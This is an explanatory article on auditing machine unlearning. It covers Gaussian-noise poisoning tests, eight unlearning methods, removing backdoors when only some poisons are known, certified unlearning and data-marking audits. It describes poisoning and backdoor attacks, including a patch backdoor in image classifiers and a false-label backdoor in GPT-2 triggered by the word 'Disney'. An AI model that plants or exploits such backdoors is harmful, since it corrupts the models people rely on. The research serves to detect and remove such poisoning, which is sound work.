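| 1 | 9.2% | 22 |
| 3 | 75% | 3 |

Someone with ten noised photographs in the training set falls between the two cases. If each photograph's score shifts by 0.346, averaging the ten scores gives a TPR of about 11% at an FPR of 1%. This test is better than chance, but too weak to show whether a company has deleted one customer's pictures.

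The average of −0.346 must reflect dependence on many of the poisons, rather than on a few that the model has memorised strongly. If a tenth of the poisons had shifts of −3.46 and the rest had none, the standard deviation of the scores would be about 1.44, but the measured value is 0.997. The dependence may still vary considerably from one poison to the next.

Some unlearning methods try to remove a sample by raising the model's loss on it, which can push the score past zero to a positive value. The model then still depends on the noise, so a tester should look at how far the average score is from zero in either direction. A method that happened to stop as the score crossed zero would pass the test without having removed the samples' influence.

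### The largest possible score

Pawelczyk and colleagues illustrate the test with an extreme case in which the input gradient consists of nothing but the noise, g = ξ. They give the mean of I in this case as √(d/2), which is 39.2 for CIFAR-10's 3,072 input values. Their own definition of I leads to a different number:

I = ⟨ξ, ξ⟩ / (ε‖ξ‖) = ‖ξ‖/ε ≈ √d

For CIFAR-10 this is about 55.4. The results differ because their calculation divides by √(2d), the standard deviation of a sum of d squared standard normal variables, instead of by ε‖g‖. The standard deviation of I is also about 0.71 in this case, not 1. By the sign argument, g = −ξ would more naturally represent a model that has memorised the noise, and it gives a mean of about −55.4.

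The score equals ‖ξ‖/ε, which is roughly √d, times the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the noise, so its magnitude cannot exceed ‖ξ‖/ε. The observed mean of −0.346 corresponds to an average cosine of about −0.006, or an angle of 90.4 degrees. In magnitude, the mean is about 160 times smaller than the corrected extreme value and 113 times smaller than the published one, so the real network is very far from the extreme case on either figure.

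The error doesn't affect the paper's conclusion that inputs with more values make the test stronger, because at a fixed cosine the mean score grows with √d under either formula. Pawelczyk and colleagues also tested this by training ResNet-18 networks on pictures ranging from 26 × 26 to 32 × 32 pixels. The score grew with picture size, with diminishing gains. The √d rule predicts an increase of about 23% over this range. But changing picture size also changes what the network can learn, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of d.

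### Whether the noise is visible

Pawelczyk and colleagues describe the noise as visually undetectable. For CIFAR-10 they set ε² = 0.32, which they treat as a variance in their algorithm but call a standard deviation in a caption. The visibility of the noise depends on which meaning applies and on the scale of the pixel values. Developers commonly scale pixel values to between 0 and 1, or standardise them by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which for CIFAR-10 is about a quarter of the full range. The table converts each combination of meaning and scale to the 255 steps of an ordinary picture file. The last column gives the length of the noise vector with pixel values from 0 to 1.

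| Meaning of 0.32 | Pixel values when the noise is added | Standard deviation of the noise, in steps | Length of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0 to 1 | 144 | 31.4 |
| Standard deviation | 0 to 1 | 82 | 17.7 |
| Variance | Standardised | 36 | 7.8 |
| Standard deviation | Standardised | 20 | 4.4 |

A perturbation that changes every value by the full 16 steps has a length of 3.48, so the noise is longer than the largest perturbation allowed in most clean-label attacks, whichever row applies. Redgrave and Czajka's participants spotted most of the pictures altered by at most 8 steps. Random noise may look different from the alterations in that study, but noise of 20 steps or more should make a small picture visibly grainy. Noise of 144 steps would hide most of the picture's content, so the label would no longer be obviously right to a human checker.

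The noise would be invisible if pixel values ran from 0 to 255, because its standard deviation would be at most 0.57 steps. But few developers train on that scale, and saving the picture with whole-number values would round about 62% of them back to their original values.

Making the noise small enough to hide would probably weaken the test. In the linear example, the shift is proportional to ε as long as the other samples dominate. If this also held for the ResNet-18 and the third row of the table applied, reducing the noise from 36 steps to 4 would reduce the shift from 0.346 to about 0.04. The average over 750 poisons would be only about one standard error from zero, and reliable detection would take almost 15,000 poisons. The true relation may be less simple. Sepahvand and colleagues, who read 0.32 as a variance, found that a smaller variance of 0.062 worked better in their experiments.

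Large noise also pushes many pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1 that a picture file can store. With a standard deviation of 0.57, this happens to a mid-grey value of 0.5 about 38% of the time, and the value has to be clipped to the nearest limit. If the tester records the noise after clipping, it depends on the picture, because dark pixels mostly receive positive noise and bright ones negative noise. The gradient also depends on the picture, so it could correlate with the recorded noise even in a model that never saw that noise, and the proof for independent models no longer applies. The tester can avoid this by recording the noise from before clipping. The proof then holds exactly, although the score may be somewhat weaker.

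Whether the noise is visible matters little to a developer testing their own model, since they don't need to deceive anyone, but it matters more to an outsider who wants to get noised pictures into someone else's training set. If that set's developer compresses or resizes the pictures, this can also remove part of the noise.

### Who could run the test

A language model first converts each token, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Because text has no pixel values to perturb, Pawelczyk and colleagues add noise with a variance of 0.1 to these embeddings when they train GPT-2 to judge whether film reviews are positive. GPT-2 is an older language model, and the version they used has 355 million weights. The noised embeddings don't correspond to any words, so nobody can add this noise by publishing text, and only people who control the training code can use Gaussian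 poisoning as a test on text.

The tester also needs the trained model's input gradients, which normally means having its weights. The developer, an auditor with full access and anyone who downloads an open-weight model all have these. In principle, an interface that returned exact probabilities could be enough. The tester could compute the loss slightly to either side of x along ξ and estimate ⟨g, ξ⟩ from the difference. Repeating this with many fresh noise vectors would show how large the product usually is for an independent model. Estimating the product would be much harder if the interface returned only the predicted label.

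Nobody can run the test on an existing model whose training data contained no recorded noise, however much access they have to the model. Someone who suspects that a company has already used their photographs has to rely on ordinary membership inference. To use Gaussian poisoning, they would have had to add the noise before the company collected the photographs, and keep both the clean photographs and the noise until after training. They would also need to know which label the company gave each photograph, because the gradient depends on it.

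### Dependence, memorisation and privacy guarantees

The score measures how strongly the input gradients of one trained model correlate with the noise added to its training data. The test compares a real poison with the same picture carrying different noise, so it tests only for dependence on the noise. Even a model trained on clean copies of all 750 pictures would therefore score close to zero. If a company deletes a noised photograph but keeps a clean duplicate, the score can correctly show no dependence on the noise while the model still depends on the photograph's content.

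Feldman's memorisation score, which compares training with and without the whole sample, can disagree with the noise score in both directions. Feldman's score is near zero for an ordinary frog picture, even if the picture's noise has left a trace in the gradients. A network may also memorise the wrong label "frog" for a picture of a truck by relying on the truck's shape and colours, while barely responding to fine random variation in the pixels. Feldman's score would then be high and the noise score close to zero.

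A score near zero also doesn't prove that the model is independent of the noise. The score averages one quantity computed at the clean inputs, so positive and negative shifts could cancel. The noise could also affect the model's predictions for other inputs without leaving a detectable correlation at the clean ones. An unlearning method could adjust the weights specifically to bring the score to zero. A score far from zero is strong evidence that the model depends on the noise, because the score's distribution for independent models is known exactly.

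A successful test shows that at least a certain amount of information leaks, while a privacy guarantee limits how much any test can extract. Differential privacy limits the factor by which training on a noise vector can raise the probability that a test flags it. A TPR of 2.4% at an FPR of 1% means that training raised this probability by a factor of about 2.4, or e^0.87, so the training procedure can't have had a privacy parameter below about 0.87. A failed test doesn't guarantee privacy, since a better test might still succeed.

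An unlearning guarantee concerns the difference between updating a model and retraining it. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) requires that the distribution of unlearned models be hard to distinguish from that of retrained ones. Developers can achieve this by adding noise to the outputs of both procedures, which reduces accuracy somewhat. A series of deletions can require more noise than a single one. The paper measures how hard the distributions are to distinguish using Gaussian differential privacy. A guarantee at level μ means that no test can distinguish them better than is possible for two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 whose means differ by μ.

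The noise test can be expressed on the same scale. For the ResNet-18 before unlearning, μ is 0.346 for a single poison and about 9.5 for the average of all 750. An unlearning method that left this model unchanged could not satisfy a guarantee for the whole forget set at any level below about 9.5. A score of zero would remove this objection but would not establish a guarantee, because the score comes from one forget set and usually only a few trained models. Sepahvand and colleagues define a standard guarantee as a single bound that holds for every training set and every forget set, so establishing one requires a mathematical proof about the unlearning procedure.

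## Experiments with the noise test after machine unlearning

Pawelczyk and colleagues used Gaussian poisoning and three kinds of attack to test eight methods of machine unlearning. They gave each method the complete list of poisons, which real developers seldom have, but no method removed every kind. Other researchers report more success, but they used different poisons, had different information about them, or measured removal differently.

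### Methods and budget

Pawelczyk and colleagues trained an image model, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs and fine-tuned a language model, GPT-2, for 10 epochs on 25,000 film reviews from IMDb. They poisoned 1.5% to 2.5% of each training set. Each unlearning method could use up to 10% of the original training computation, which meant 10 epochs for the image model and one for GPT-2. They usually averaged results over eight runs for images and five for text.

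The eight methods work as follows:

- Gradient descent continues ordinary training, but only on the retain set.
- Noisy gradient descent does the same and adds random noise to every update.
- Gradient ascent changes the weights so that the loss on the forget set rises.
- NegGrad+ combines descent on the retain set with ascent on the forget set.
- CFk continues training on the retain set but changes only the last few layers, in this case three.
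- EUk resets the last three layers to random weights and trains them again on the retain set.
- SCRUB trains a copy of the model to match the original's predictions on the retain set and to depart from them on the forget set.
- Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) involves no further training. It shrinks the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the training data as a whole.

### Noise in the image classifier

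The table shows how well the noise test still identified single poisons after unlearning with six of the methods. A retrained model should score 0.010, which is chance.

| Model | TPR at FPR 0.01, 1.5% poisoned | Test accuracy | TPR at FPR 0.01, 2.5% poisoned | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.028 | – | 0.031 | – |
| Gradient descent | 0.028 | 90.2% | 0.029 | 89.4% |
| CFk | 0.027 | 90.2% | 0.030 | 89.4% |
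| EUk | 0.026 | 88.8% | 0.024 | 87.9% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.024 | 85.0% | 0.023 | 86.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.018 | 62.1% | 0.016 | 71.9% |
| Noisy gradient descent | 0.015 | 87.3% | 0.016 | 86.5% |
| Retrained without the poisons | 0.010 | 89.9% | 0.010 | 90.6% |

Eight runs with 750 poisons each give 6,000 scores, so the standard error of these rates is about 0.002. The small differences between gradient descent, CFk and the model before unlearning are therefore not meaningful. Noisy gradient descent clearly removed part of the trace, but its rate of 0.015 is still about three standard errors above chance. SCRUB and SSD also left a detectable trace. Pawelczyk and colleagues tried a range of settings for SSD, and the stronger ones began to damage the model while many poisons remained identifiable.

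Noisy gradient descent looks better than it is when poisons are judged one at a time. In one run, the mean score moved from −0.346 before unlearning to −0.234 afterwards, so about two thirds of the shift remained. Over 750 poisons, that remaining mean is 6.4 standard errors from zero. The method was still improving when its budget ran out, with the TPR falling from 0.020 after six epochs to 0.017 after eight and 0.015 after ten.

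EUk wipes the last three layers completely, yet the TPR hardly fell at the lower poison fraction. Much of the trace is therefore probably in the earlier layers, which are closer to the pixels.

### Why gradient ascent damages the model

Gradient ascent removed more of the trace than most methods, but the model's accuracy fell to 62.1%. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, explain why this is likely when the forget set is a random sample. For a model retrained without them, those samples are just like test data. If the forget set has |F| samples, the chance that the retrained model's accuracy on them differs from its accuracy on fresh data by at least ε is at most

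2 exp(−2|F|ε²)

For 750 samples and a difference of five percentage points, this is about 0.047. A retrained CIFAR-10 model with 90% test accuracy should therefore also correctly classify about 90% of the clean versions of the poisons. Gradient ascent keeps lowering accuracy on the forget set, and accuracy on the test images falls too because they come from the same source.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also show how gradient ascent can seem to work. They compared the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. For a forget set of only ten random pictures, some runs came close to the retrained models without damaging the model, but only with the right learning rate and stopping point. A developer without retrained models for comparison would not know when to stop. In their analysis of logistic regression, combining ascent with descent on the retain set can move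 the model away from the retrained solution from the start, so stopping early does not help.

### What the standard membership test missed

Pawelczyk and colleagues also ran the simple membership test with a loss threshold. Most methods appeared to have unlearned the forget set by this test. But at low false-positive rates the test was no better than chance even before unlearning, so its result afterwards is not evidence of what the methods removed.

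This agrees with Carlini and colleagues' earlier finding that a loss threshold does not reliably identify any members. It does not show that the noise test is better than every membership test, because the strongest ones might also have detected the forget set.

### The weak signal in GPT-2

For GPT-2, Pawelczyk and colleagues report the TPR at an FPR of 0.1, so chance is a TPR of 0.1. With 1.5% of the reviews poisoned, the TPR was only 0.119 before any unlearning. That rate was measured on 375 poisons in each of five runs and is less than three standard errors above chance. After unlearning, it was 0.119 for gradient descent, 0.121 for noisy gradient descent and 0.117 for SCRUB. Even a perfect method could have lowered it by only 0.019, to chance, so it is impossible to tell from these results whether any method succeeded.

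The test is more informative at a poison fraction of 2.5%, where the TPR before unlearning was 0.143. Gradient descent left it at 0.144 and NegGrad+ at 0.146, so neither removed the trace. Noisy gradient descent lowered it to 0.110 and SCRUB to 0.130, but both resulting models had an accuracy of about 82% or less, compared with 88.5% for retraining.

GPT-2 may have learned a lot from the poisoned reviews even if the signal is weak, because a model can depend on a review's content while barely responding to small random changes in the embeddings.

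### Unlearning poisons that change predictions

For targeted poisoning, Pawelczyk and colleagues used gradient matching with 750 poisons and a limit of 16/255. The attack succeeded on only about 29 of 100 random test pictures, far below the rates in earlier experiments. Unlearning can only be judged on the pictures where the attack succeeded. Gradient descent, CFk and EUk hardly reduced the attack's success. Gradient ascent reduced it somewhat, but also lowered test accuracy by well over ten percentage points.

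The attack on GPT-2 was a backdoor with false labels. The training set contained 355 reviews with the word "Disney", and changing their labels taught the model to give the attacker's answer whenever that word appeared. None of the unlearning methods removed this backdoor. EUk reduced the model's accuracy to 0%, probably because the new final layers could not relearn to produce words in one epoch.

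Gradient-cancelling poisons, which lower accuracy on all test pictures, were easier to counteract. The next table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 10 epochs of unlearning.

| Model | 750 poisons | 1,000 poisons | 1,250 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 81.67% | 77.20% | 69.62% |
| Gradient descent | 87.71% | 87.57% | 86.69% |
| SCRUB | 85.48% | 85.45% | 84.15% |
| CFk | 71.20% | 72.69% | 63.80% |
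| EUk | 49.90% | 50.65% | 43.26% |
| Gradient ascent and NegGrad+ | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Retrained without the poisons | 89.24% | 89.24% | 89.24% |

Gradient descent recovered 80% of the lost accuracy with 750 poisons and 87% with 1,250. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that SCRUB completely fails against these poisons, but by their own numbers it recovered half of the lost accuracy with 750 poisons and about three quarters with 1,250. CFk and EUk reduced accuracy further. Both keep the early layers fixed, and new final layers can do little with features that the poisons have spoiled.

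Pawelczyk and colleagues list an accuracy of 87.04% for retraining with two epochs, compared with 83.67% for gradient descent. If the retrained model started from random weights, retraining was better than unlearning for the same amount of computation, and there was no reason to unlearn. But 87% would be unusually high for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch for two epochs, so the two columns may not be directly comparable.

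### Two explanations for the failures

Pawelczyk and colleagues propose two reasons why unlearning has trouble with poisons, and they test each on a simple model with a single best solution. The first is that poisons move the weights much further than ordinary samples do, so a method with a small budget cannot move the weights back. To test this, they trained logistic regressions on features from a clean ResNet-18, with and without 384 poisons. Removing the poisons changed the weights far more than removing 384 random clean samples did. This held for both targeted and gradient-cancelling poisons.

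Their other idea is that if poisons push the weights at right angles to the gradients of clean samples, further training on clean data cannot reverse the push. They tested this with linear regression on 10,000 artificial samples of 1,000 values each. The first 50 values had a variance of 1 and the other 950 a variance of 0.0001. They added 1,000 gradient-cancelling poisons, and for comparison chose 3,200 clean samples whose removal would change the weights by the same amount. The change in weights needed to unlearn the poisons was nearly at right angles to the clean gradients.

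Direction matters because gradient descent shrinks a displacement of the weights faster in some directions than in others. In linear regression, each step multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the curvature of the loss in the direction of the displacement. The curvature is proportional to the variance of the clean inputs in that direction. If ηλ = 0.01, 0.004% of the displacement remains after 1,000 steps. If the variance is 10,000 times smaller, ηλ is 0.000001 and 99.9% remains. The artificial data had this ratio of variances, so the experiment shows that the effect is possible but not that it is common in real data.

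Pawelczyk and colleagues tested neither explanation with Gaussian noise. The size of the shift seems unlikely to explain the Gaussian results, since random perturbations mostly cancel and should move the weights less than crafted ones. The results for gradient cancelling are also evidence against it. Those poisons lowered the model's accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, and gradient descent reversed most of the damage but did not remove the nearly harmless Gaussian noise. This evidence is not conclusive, because a model can regain its accuracy without returning to the weights it would have had without the poisons.

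The explanation based on direction is more plausible for Gaussian noise. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so clean pictures vary little in the fine-grained directions that account for most of the noise. Training on clean pictures would then do little to change the noise's effect on the weights. This would also explain why noisy gradient descent did best, since random updates disturb the weights in every direction. Confirming this explanation would require measuring the angle between the clean gradients and the weight shift caused by the noise in a deep network.

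### Removing a backdoor when some poisons are unknown

A developer who inspects a random tenth of the training data will find only about a tenth of the poisons. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) studies this case. Retraining is then no longer a reliable baseline, because the retain set still contains the other poisons. The aim is instead to correct the model's behaviour on the inputs the attack affects. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) uses the same definition and notes that the task gets harder as the share of poisons identified falls.

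Goel and colleagues put a small white patch on 500 CIFAR-10 training pictures and labelled them all as one class. Removing the poisoned pictures a developer had found and retraining did not help until they made up at least 80% of the 500. The 100 that remained at that point, 0.2% of the training set, were enough to keep the backdoor working. Most unlearning methods imitate retraining and failed in the same way.

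SSD was the exception, and it removed the backdoor with only 10% of the poisons identified. It estimates how sensitive the loss is to each weight, once for the known poisons and once for the training data. If a weight is 800 times as important for the poisons, SSD can divide it by 800. Some weights in the backdoored network had ratios that high, presumably because they connect the patch to the attacker's label. The unknown poisons use the same patch and so depend on the same weights.

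But this reduced accuracy on normal pictures by 8.94 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.25 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. SSD also failed completely when Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of many cats and dogs instead of adding a patch. No weight then had a ratio above 200, which suggests that the false labels had affected many weights a little rather than a few weights a lot.

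Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, reduced the damage to accuracy with two changes. The first makes the estimates of importance less prone to extreme values, so that the method shrinks fewer weights by mistake. Under the second, the developer shrinks more and more weights and stops when the share of known poisons that still get the attacker's label has fallen to a fifth of its original value. The share should not fall to zero, because about a tenth of the CIFAR-10 poisons really belong to the attacker's class and the model should keep classifying them that way.

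They repeated the patch experiments with 0.2%, 1% and 2% of the data poisoned, and with 10% to 100% of the poisons known. They measured the share of pictures with a patch that got their true label again, relative to a model retrained without any poisons.

| Method | Corrected, 10–100% of poisons known | Change in normal accuracy (points) | Corrected, one poison known |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 18.24% | 0 | 18.24% |
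| Retraining without the known poisons | 40.68% | +0.04 | 19.49% |
| SSD | 83.41% | −5.68 | 18.24% |
| Potion | 93.72% | −1.41 | 68.01% |

On CIFAR-10, Potion took about 11 seconds, while retraining took 141 seconds. The result with a single known poison is remarkable, but every poison in these experiments carried the same patch, so one example contained the pattern the method had to detect.

### Tracing poisons from one wrong prediction

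A developer may notice a wrong prediction before finding any poison. Li and colleagues start from one such test picture. Because ordinary influence scores are unreliable for this purpose, their method, Δ-Influence, looks at how the scores change:

1. Compute the influence of every training sample on the wrong prediction.
2. Blur, rotate or recolour the test picture, give it a random label, and compute the influences again.
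3. Repeat this with several different alterations.
4. Flag the training samples whose influence drops sharply nearly every time.
5. Unlearn the flagged samples, for instance by retraining without them.

The altered picture breaks the link between the poisons and the attacker's label, so the poisons' influence falls sharply. The influence of clean samples goes up in some cases and down in others. Li and colleagues tried the method on a patch backdoor, a backdoor with a faint pattern across the whole picture, and gradient matching, each on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. After retraining, the attack's success rate was below 5% in all six cases, compared with three for the next best detection methods.

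For gradient matching on CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence found only 19.4% of the 500 poisons, or about 97, yet retraining without the flagged samples reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 0%. When Li and colleagues removed the other 403 poisons instead, the attack still worked every time. They conclude that a few poisons cause nearly all of the attack's effect. But only 3.3% of the flagged samples were poisons, so the first removal, unlike the second, also took out roughly 2,800 clean pictures. The method had selected those pictures for their influence on the target, and removing them may have helped to restore the right prediction. Removing the 97 poisons alone would show whether removing the clean pictures made a difference.

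Continuing to train all layers without the flagged samples worked about as well as retraining. SSD and SCRUB also stopped the attacks but lost more accuracy, because they also targeted the many clean pictures in the flagged set. Starting from a known training poison instead of the wrong prediction was unreliable. On CIFAR-10 it found only 8.4% of the gradient-matching poisons, and the attack still succeeded every time.

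### How long a sample takes to unlearn

Like Li and colleagues, Sepahvand and colleagues found that ordinary further training can be enough, and they studied how many steps of it different samples need. Their theory, which applies to training with added noise, bounds the gap between the distributions of unlearned and retrained models by a term that shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, plus a floor that further steps do not reduce. The floor exists because the original training had not fully settled and unlearning adds extra steps. The exponential term starts higher for a sample with a larger privacy loss, their measure of how much that sample can affect the model. The number of steps needed therefore grows with the logarithm of the privacy loss. If a loss of 10 rather than 1 adds 500 steps, a loss of 100 adds roughly another 500.

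The experiments used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, with and without added noise, and five forget sets of 1,000 pictures each, with increasing privacy losses. Training then continued on the retain set for up to 25 epochs, to measure how long the model took to come within 5% of a retrained one. The measures were accuracy on the forget set, a membership test and the Gaussian Unlearning Score. Sets with higher privacy losses took longer to unlearn, even without added noise.

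Sepahvand and colleagues also compared the weights. They matched up equivalent neurons in the unlearned model and a retrained one, then measured how far the loss rose along a straight line between the two models. After unlearning, the rise was about as small as between two retrained models. The theory does not yet cover sets of samples well, as the best available bound was the same for forget sets that clearly needed different numbers of steps.

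### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in the poisons they used, in what the unlearning method knew and in what counted as success.

| Study | Samples to unlearn | What the method knows | What counts as removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | Gaussian noise and three kinds of attack | Every poison | No trace of the noise, or the same predictions as after retraining |
| Goel and colleagues | Patch backdoor, swapped labels | 10–100% of the poisons | True labels on affected test pictures |
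| Schoepf and colleagues | Patch backdoor | One poison, or 10–100% | True labels on pictures with the patch |
| Li and colleagues | Two backdoors, gradient matching | One wrong prediction | The attack works less than 5% of the time |
| Sepahvand and colleagues | Training pictures grouped by privacy loss, with noise for the Gaussian score | The whole forget set | Within 5% of a retrained model |

The type of poison probably explains most of the disagreement about SSD. In a patch backdoor, all the poisoned pictures share one pattern, which a few weights can detect. With Gaussian noise, every poison has its own random pattern, so the poisons' combined effect is unlikely to be confined to a small group of weights. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest instead that SSD failed because their attacks were "more adversarial in nature". This may be true of gradient matching, but Gaussian noise is not optimised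 against the model.

The measure of success also matters. A model that correctly labels every picture with a patch passes the test in *Potion*, even if its weights still carry traces of the poisons. That is enough for a developer who wants to stop an attack, but not for a person who has a right to have their data deleted, for whom the noise test is more relevant.

The studies by Li and colleagues and Pawelczyk and colleagues conflict directly on gradient matching. Both used a ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 and a limit of 16/255, but further training stopped the attack only in Li and colleagues' study. One difference is that Li and colleagues' forget set included thousands of clean pictures with some influence on the target, while Pawelczyk and colleagues kept all the clean pictures in the retain set. Knowing exactly which pictures were poisoned may therefore have been a disadvantage. Chance may also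 have played a part, because Li and colleagues averaged over only three random seeds and each attack of this kind has a single target picture.

The conflict over Gaussian noise has other possible causes. Sepahvand and colleagues allowed 25 epochs of unlearning after 150 epochs of training, or 17% of the original training, and searched for the best learning rate. Pawelczyk and colleagues allowed 10% and used a fixed rate of 0.001. A higher rate changes the weights more in each epoch and so removes more of the noise's effect. Sepahvand and colleagues also used noise with a variance of 0.062 instead of 0.32. If the score is proportional to the size of the noise, as in the previous section's linear example, this would reduce a starting value of 0.346 to about 0.15 and leave less to remove. Their criterion is also hard to interpret for this score, because a retrained model's score is close to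 zero, and so is 5% of it. An experiment that changed only the learning rate, with the same noise and forget set, would show how much that rate contributes to the conflict.

### Methods with proven guarantees

One way to guarantee unlearning is to arrange training so that deletion is easy. A 2021 method by Bourtoule and colleagues splits the data into parts and trains a separate model on each, so deleting a sample requires retraining only one model. But if there were 20 parts, 750 randomly placed poisons would almost certainly affect all of them, and the developer would have to retrain every model. Goel and colleagues also note that such methods become much less efficient as deletions increase.

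The alternative is to update the model approximately and add enough noise to hide the remaining difference. Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026), in *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, use a standard definition with two parameters, ε and δ. For every retain set R and every forget set U up to a given size, and for any set W of possible models,

Pr[unlearned model ∈ W] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model ∈ W] + δ

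and the same must hold with the two models exchanged. In their setting, retraining adds noise too. The formula resembles differential privacy, but it only has to hide what the developer deleted from this training set, not every possible change to every possible one.

Heinzler and colleagues show that this allows less noise. Developers have usually set the noise by the largest change that a deletion could cause in any possible dataset. It is enough to consider the largest change that adding samples to the actual retain set could cause. If this change is s, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of

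σ = (s/ε) × √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

gives the guarantee when ε and δ are below 1.

For example, suppose a group's ages can range from 0 to 100, the median age of the retained people is 40, and the next people in order are 39 and 41. If the developer deleted at most two people, the median before deletion was within one year of 40, so s = 1. In the worst possible dataset, where everyone is aged either 0 or 100, deleting two people could move the median by 100 years. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 10 years for the first dataset and about 970 years for the worst one.

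Under the guarantee with these parameters, any test that wrongly flags 1% of retrained models can flag at most 1.65% of unlearned ones, including a test on the average score of the whole forget set. After noisy gradient descent on CIFAR-10, that average was 6.4 standard errors from zero. If this run was typical, a test that wrongly flags 1% of retrained models would flag nearly all models unlearned this way, so the method as Pawelczyk and colleagues ran it cannot meet the guarantee.

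Heinzler and colleagues apply their result to problems such as finding the main directions of variation in a dataset and training support vector machines. They also improve two existing unlearning algorithms by using the curvature of the loss on the retain set instead of a worst-case value. They do not address how to compute the required quantities efficiently, some of which require knowing the whole retain set. Later work on auditing uses the same comparison with a fixed retain set to test unlearning algorithms.

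Unlearning is harder to guarantee for deep networks because their loss has many minima. Sepahvand and colleagues build on a 2024 method that provides guarantees for such models by adding noise during both training and unlearning. They point out that methods with such guarantees have so far had larger errors than methods without them. Per-sample privacy losses improve the trade-off between guarantees and error for single samples, but there is still no similarly tight analysis for a whole forget set.

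Even a perfect unlearning guarantee would be of limited use against an attack that the developer has only partly discovered. A model that meets the guarantee is like one retrained on the retain set, which still contains the poisons the developer missed. In the patch experiments by Goel and colleagues, a developer who had found 70% of the poisons would get a model that meets the guarantee and still has the backdoor.

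## Experiments with other marked or planted training data

Gaussian poisoning is one of several tests in which the tester builds a random choice into the training data, then checks whether the trained model reflects it more strongly than chance would explain. The table compares four others.

| What the tester plants | What the tester looks for | Access needed after training | What limits false alarms |
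|---|---|---|---|
| Images whose features lean in a secret direction | The same direction in the last layer's weights | Weights, and the labels used in training | The direction was random |
| One of two versions of each item | A preference for the published version | Predictions | A coin toss picked the version |
| Text with a hidden pattern | The pattern in the model's replies or probabilities | Replies, sometimes probabilities | A secret random key set the pattern |
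| Canaries, samples planted so that their traces can be looked for later | Correct guesses about which canaries the model trained on | Weights or predictions, and control of the training set | A coin toss decided on each canary |

### Radioactive data

The last layer of an image classifier has one vector of weights for each class. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020), in *Radioactive data*, use this to mark images. For each class, the owner of the images picks a secret random direction u in feature space, then changes the pixels of some images in that class, within a limit, so that their features move along u. Training fits the class's weight vector w to these features, so w turns slightly towards u.

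To test a model, the owner computes the cosine of the angle between u and w. If the model never saw the marked images, u is just a random direction relative to w, and the cosine has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/d, where d is the number of features. ResNet-18 has 512 features, so chance typically produces cosines of about 0.044, and a cosine of 0.2 would be 4.5 standard deviations from zero. The owner converts each class's cosine into a p-value, the probability that an unmarked model would score at least as high, and combines the classes with

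Z = −2 Σ ln pᵢ

which follows a known distribution if the model is unmarked. Ten classes with p-values of 0.1 would each be unremarkable, but together they give a p-value of about 0.0008.

A network trained from random weights arranges its features differently from the network the owner used to make the marks. The owner therefore uses unmarked images to fit a linear map from one set of features to the other before comparing directions.

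Sablayrolles and colleagues marked 1% of ImageNet, or about 13 images per class, typically shifting a colour value by 2 on a 0–255 scale. The test for these marks gave a p-value of about 0.0001 for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, and the network's accuracy hardly changed. The p-values were about 10⁻⁷ for a ResNet-50 and 0.007 for a VGG-16. Random cropping during training made the marks easier to detect, whereas it weakens most targeted poisons. As a check, two networks trained on unmarked data had p-values of 0.15 and 0.51. Two networks are too few to confirm a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, but the random choice of u guarantees that rate without such checks.

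The test is much weaker without access to the model's weights. When Sablayrolles and colleagues only compared the model's loss on marked and unmarked images, they needed to mark about 20% of the training set. If the model returns full probabilities, the data's owner can train a copy to imitate them and examine the copy's weights. This worked with as little as 2% of the training set marked. Sablayrolles and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who analysed the features would probably find the marks.

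A positive result shows that the model has learned something from the marked set, but is little evidence of whether it memorised any one image. All the marked images in a class share a direction, so removing one would barely change w, and that image's score on Feldman's measure could be close to zero. The marks were stronger in classes that were difficult for the network to learn. This suggests that networks rely more on a mark when the images' real content is hard to learn, much as they use error-minimising noise as a shortcut.

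### Two versions and a coin toss

Huang, Gong and Reiter (2024), in *A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models*, developed an audit that needs neither the weights nor the labels. For images it works as follows:

1. Make two versions of each image x, namely x + δ and x − δ. The mark δ changes each colour value by at most 10 steps and makes the features of the two versions as different as possible.
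2. Toss a coin, publish one version and keep the other secret.
3. Once a suspect model is available, query it with both versions and compute a membership score for each.
4. Count how often the published version scores higher.

If the model never trained on the published images, the two versions of each image differ only in the coin toss that chose which to publish, so the published one scores higher half the time. With 1,000 images, the probability that the published version scores higher for 560 or more is below one in 10,000. This holds for any kind of model and any membership score. A score that detects membership poorly can make the audit miss real use of the data, but it can't cause extra false alarms.

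Since queries cost money, the owner can check the images in random order and stop early. After each comparison, the owner computes a confidence interval for the final count and stops once its lower end reaches a threshold. With the paper's settings, the false-alarm rate is below 5%, with up to 2.5% from a wrong interval and up to 2.5% from lucky coin tosses. For 5,000 images, the formula gives a threshold of about 2,640, or 52.8%.

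Huang, Gong and Reiter compared this audit with radioactive data, limiting both to a 5% false-alarm rate. The table gives the number of detections in 20 trials. The two-version audit had access only to the model's predicted labels, while the test for radioactive data had access to the model's weights and every training label.

| Dataset | Audit | 1% marked | 2% marked | 5% marked | 10% marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
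| CIFAR-10 | Two versions | 8 | 11 | 19 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | Radioactive data | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
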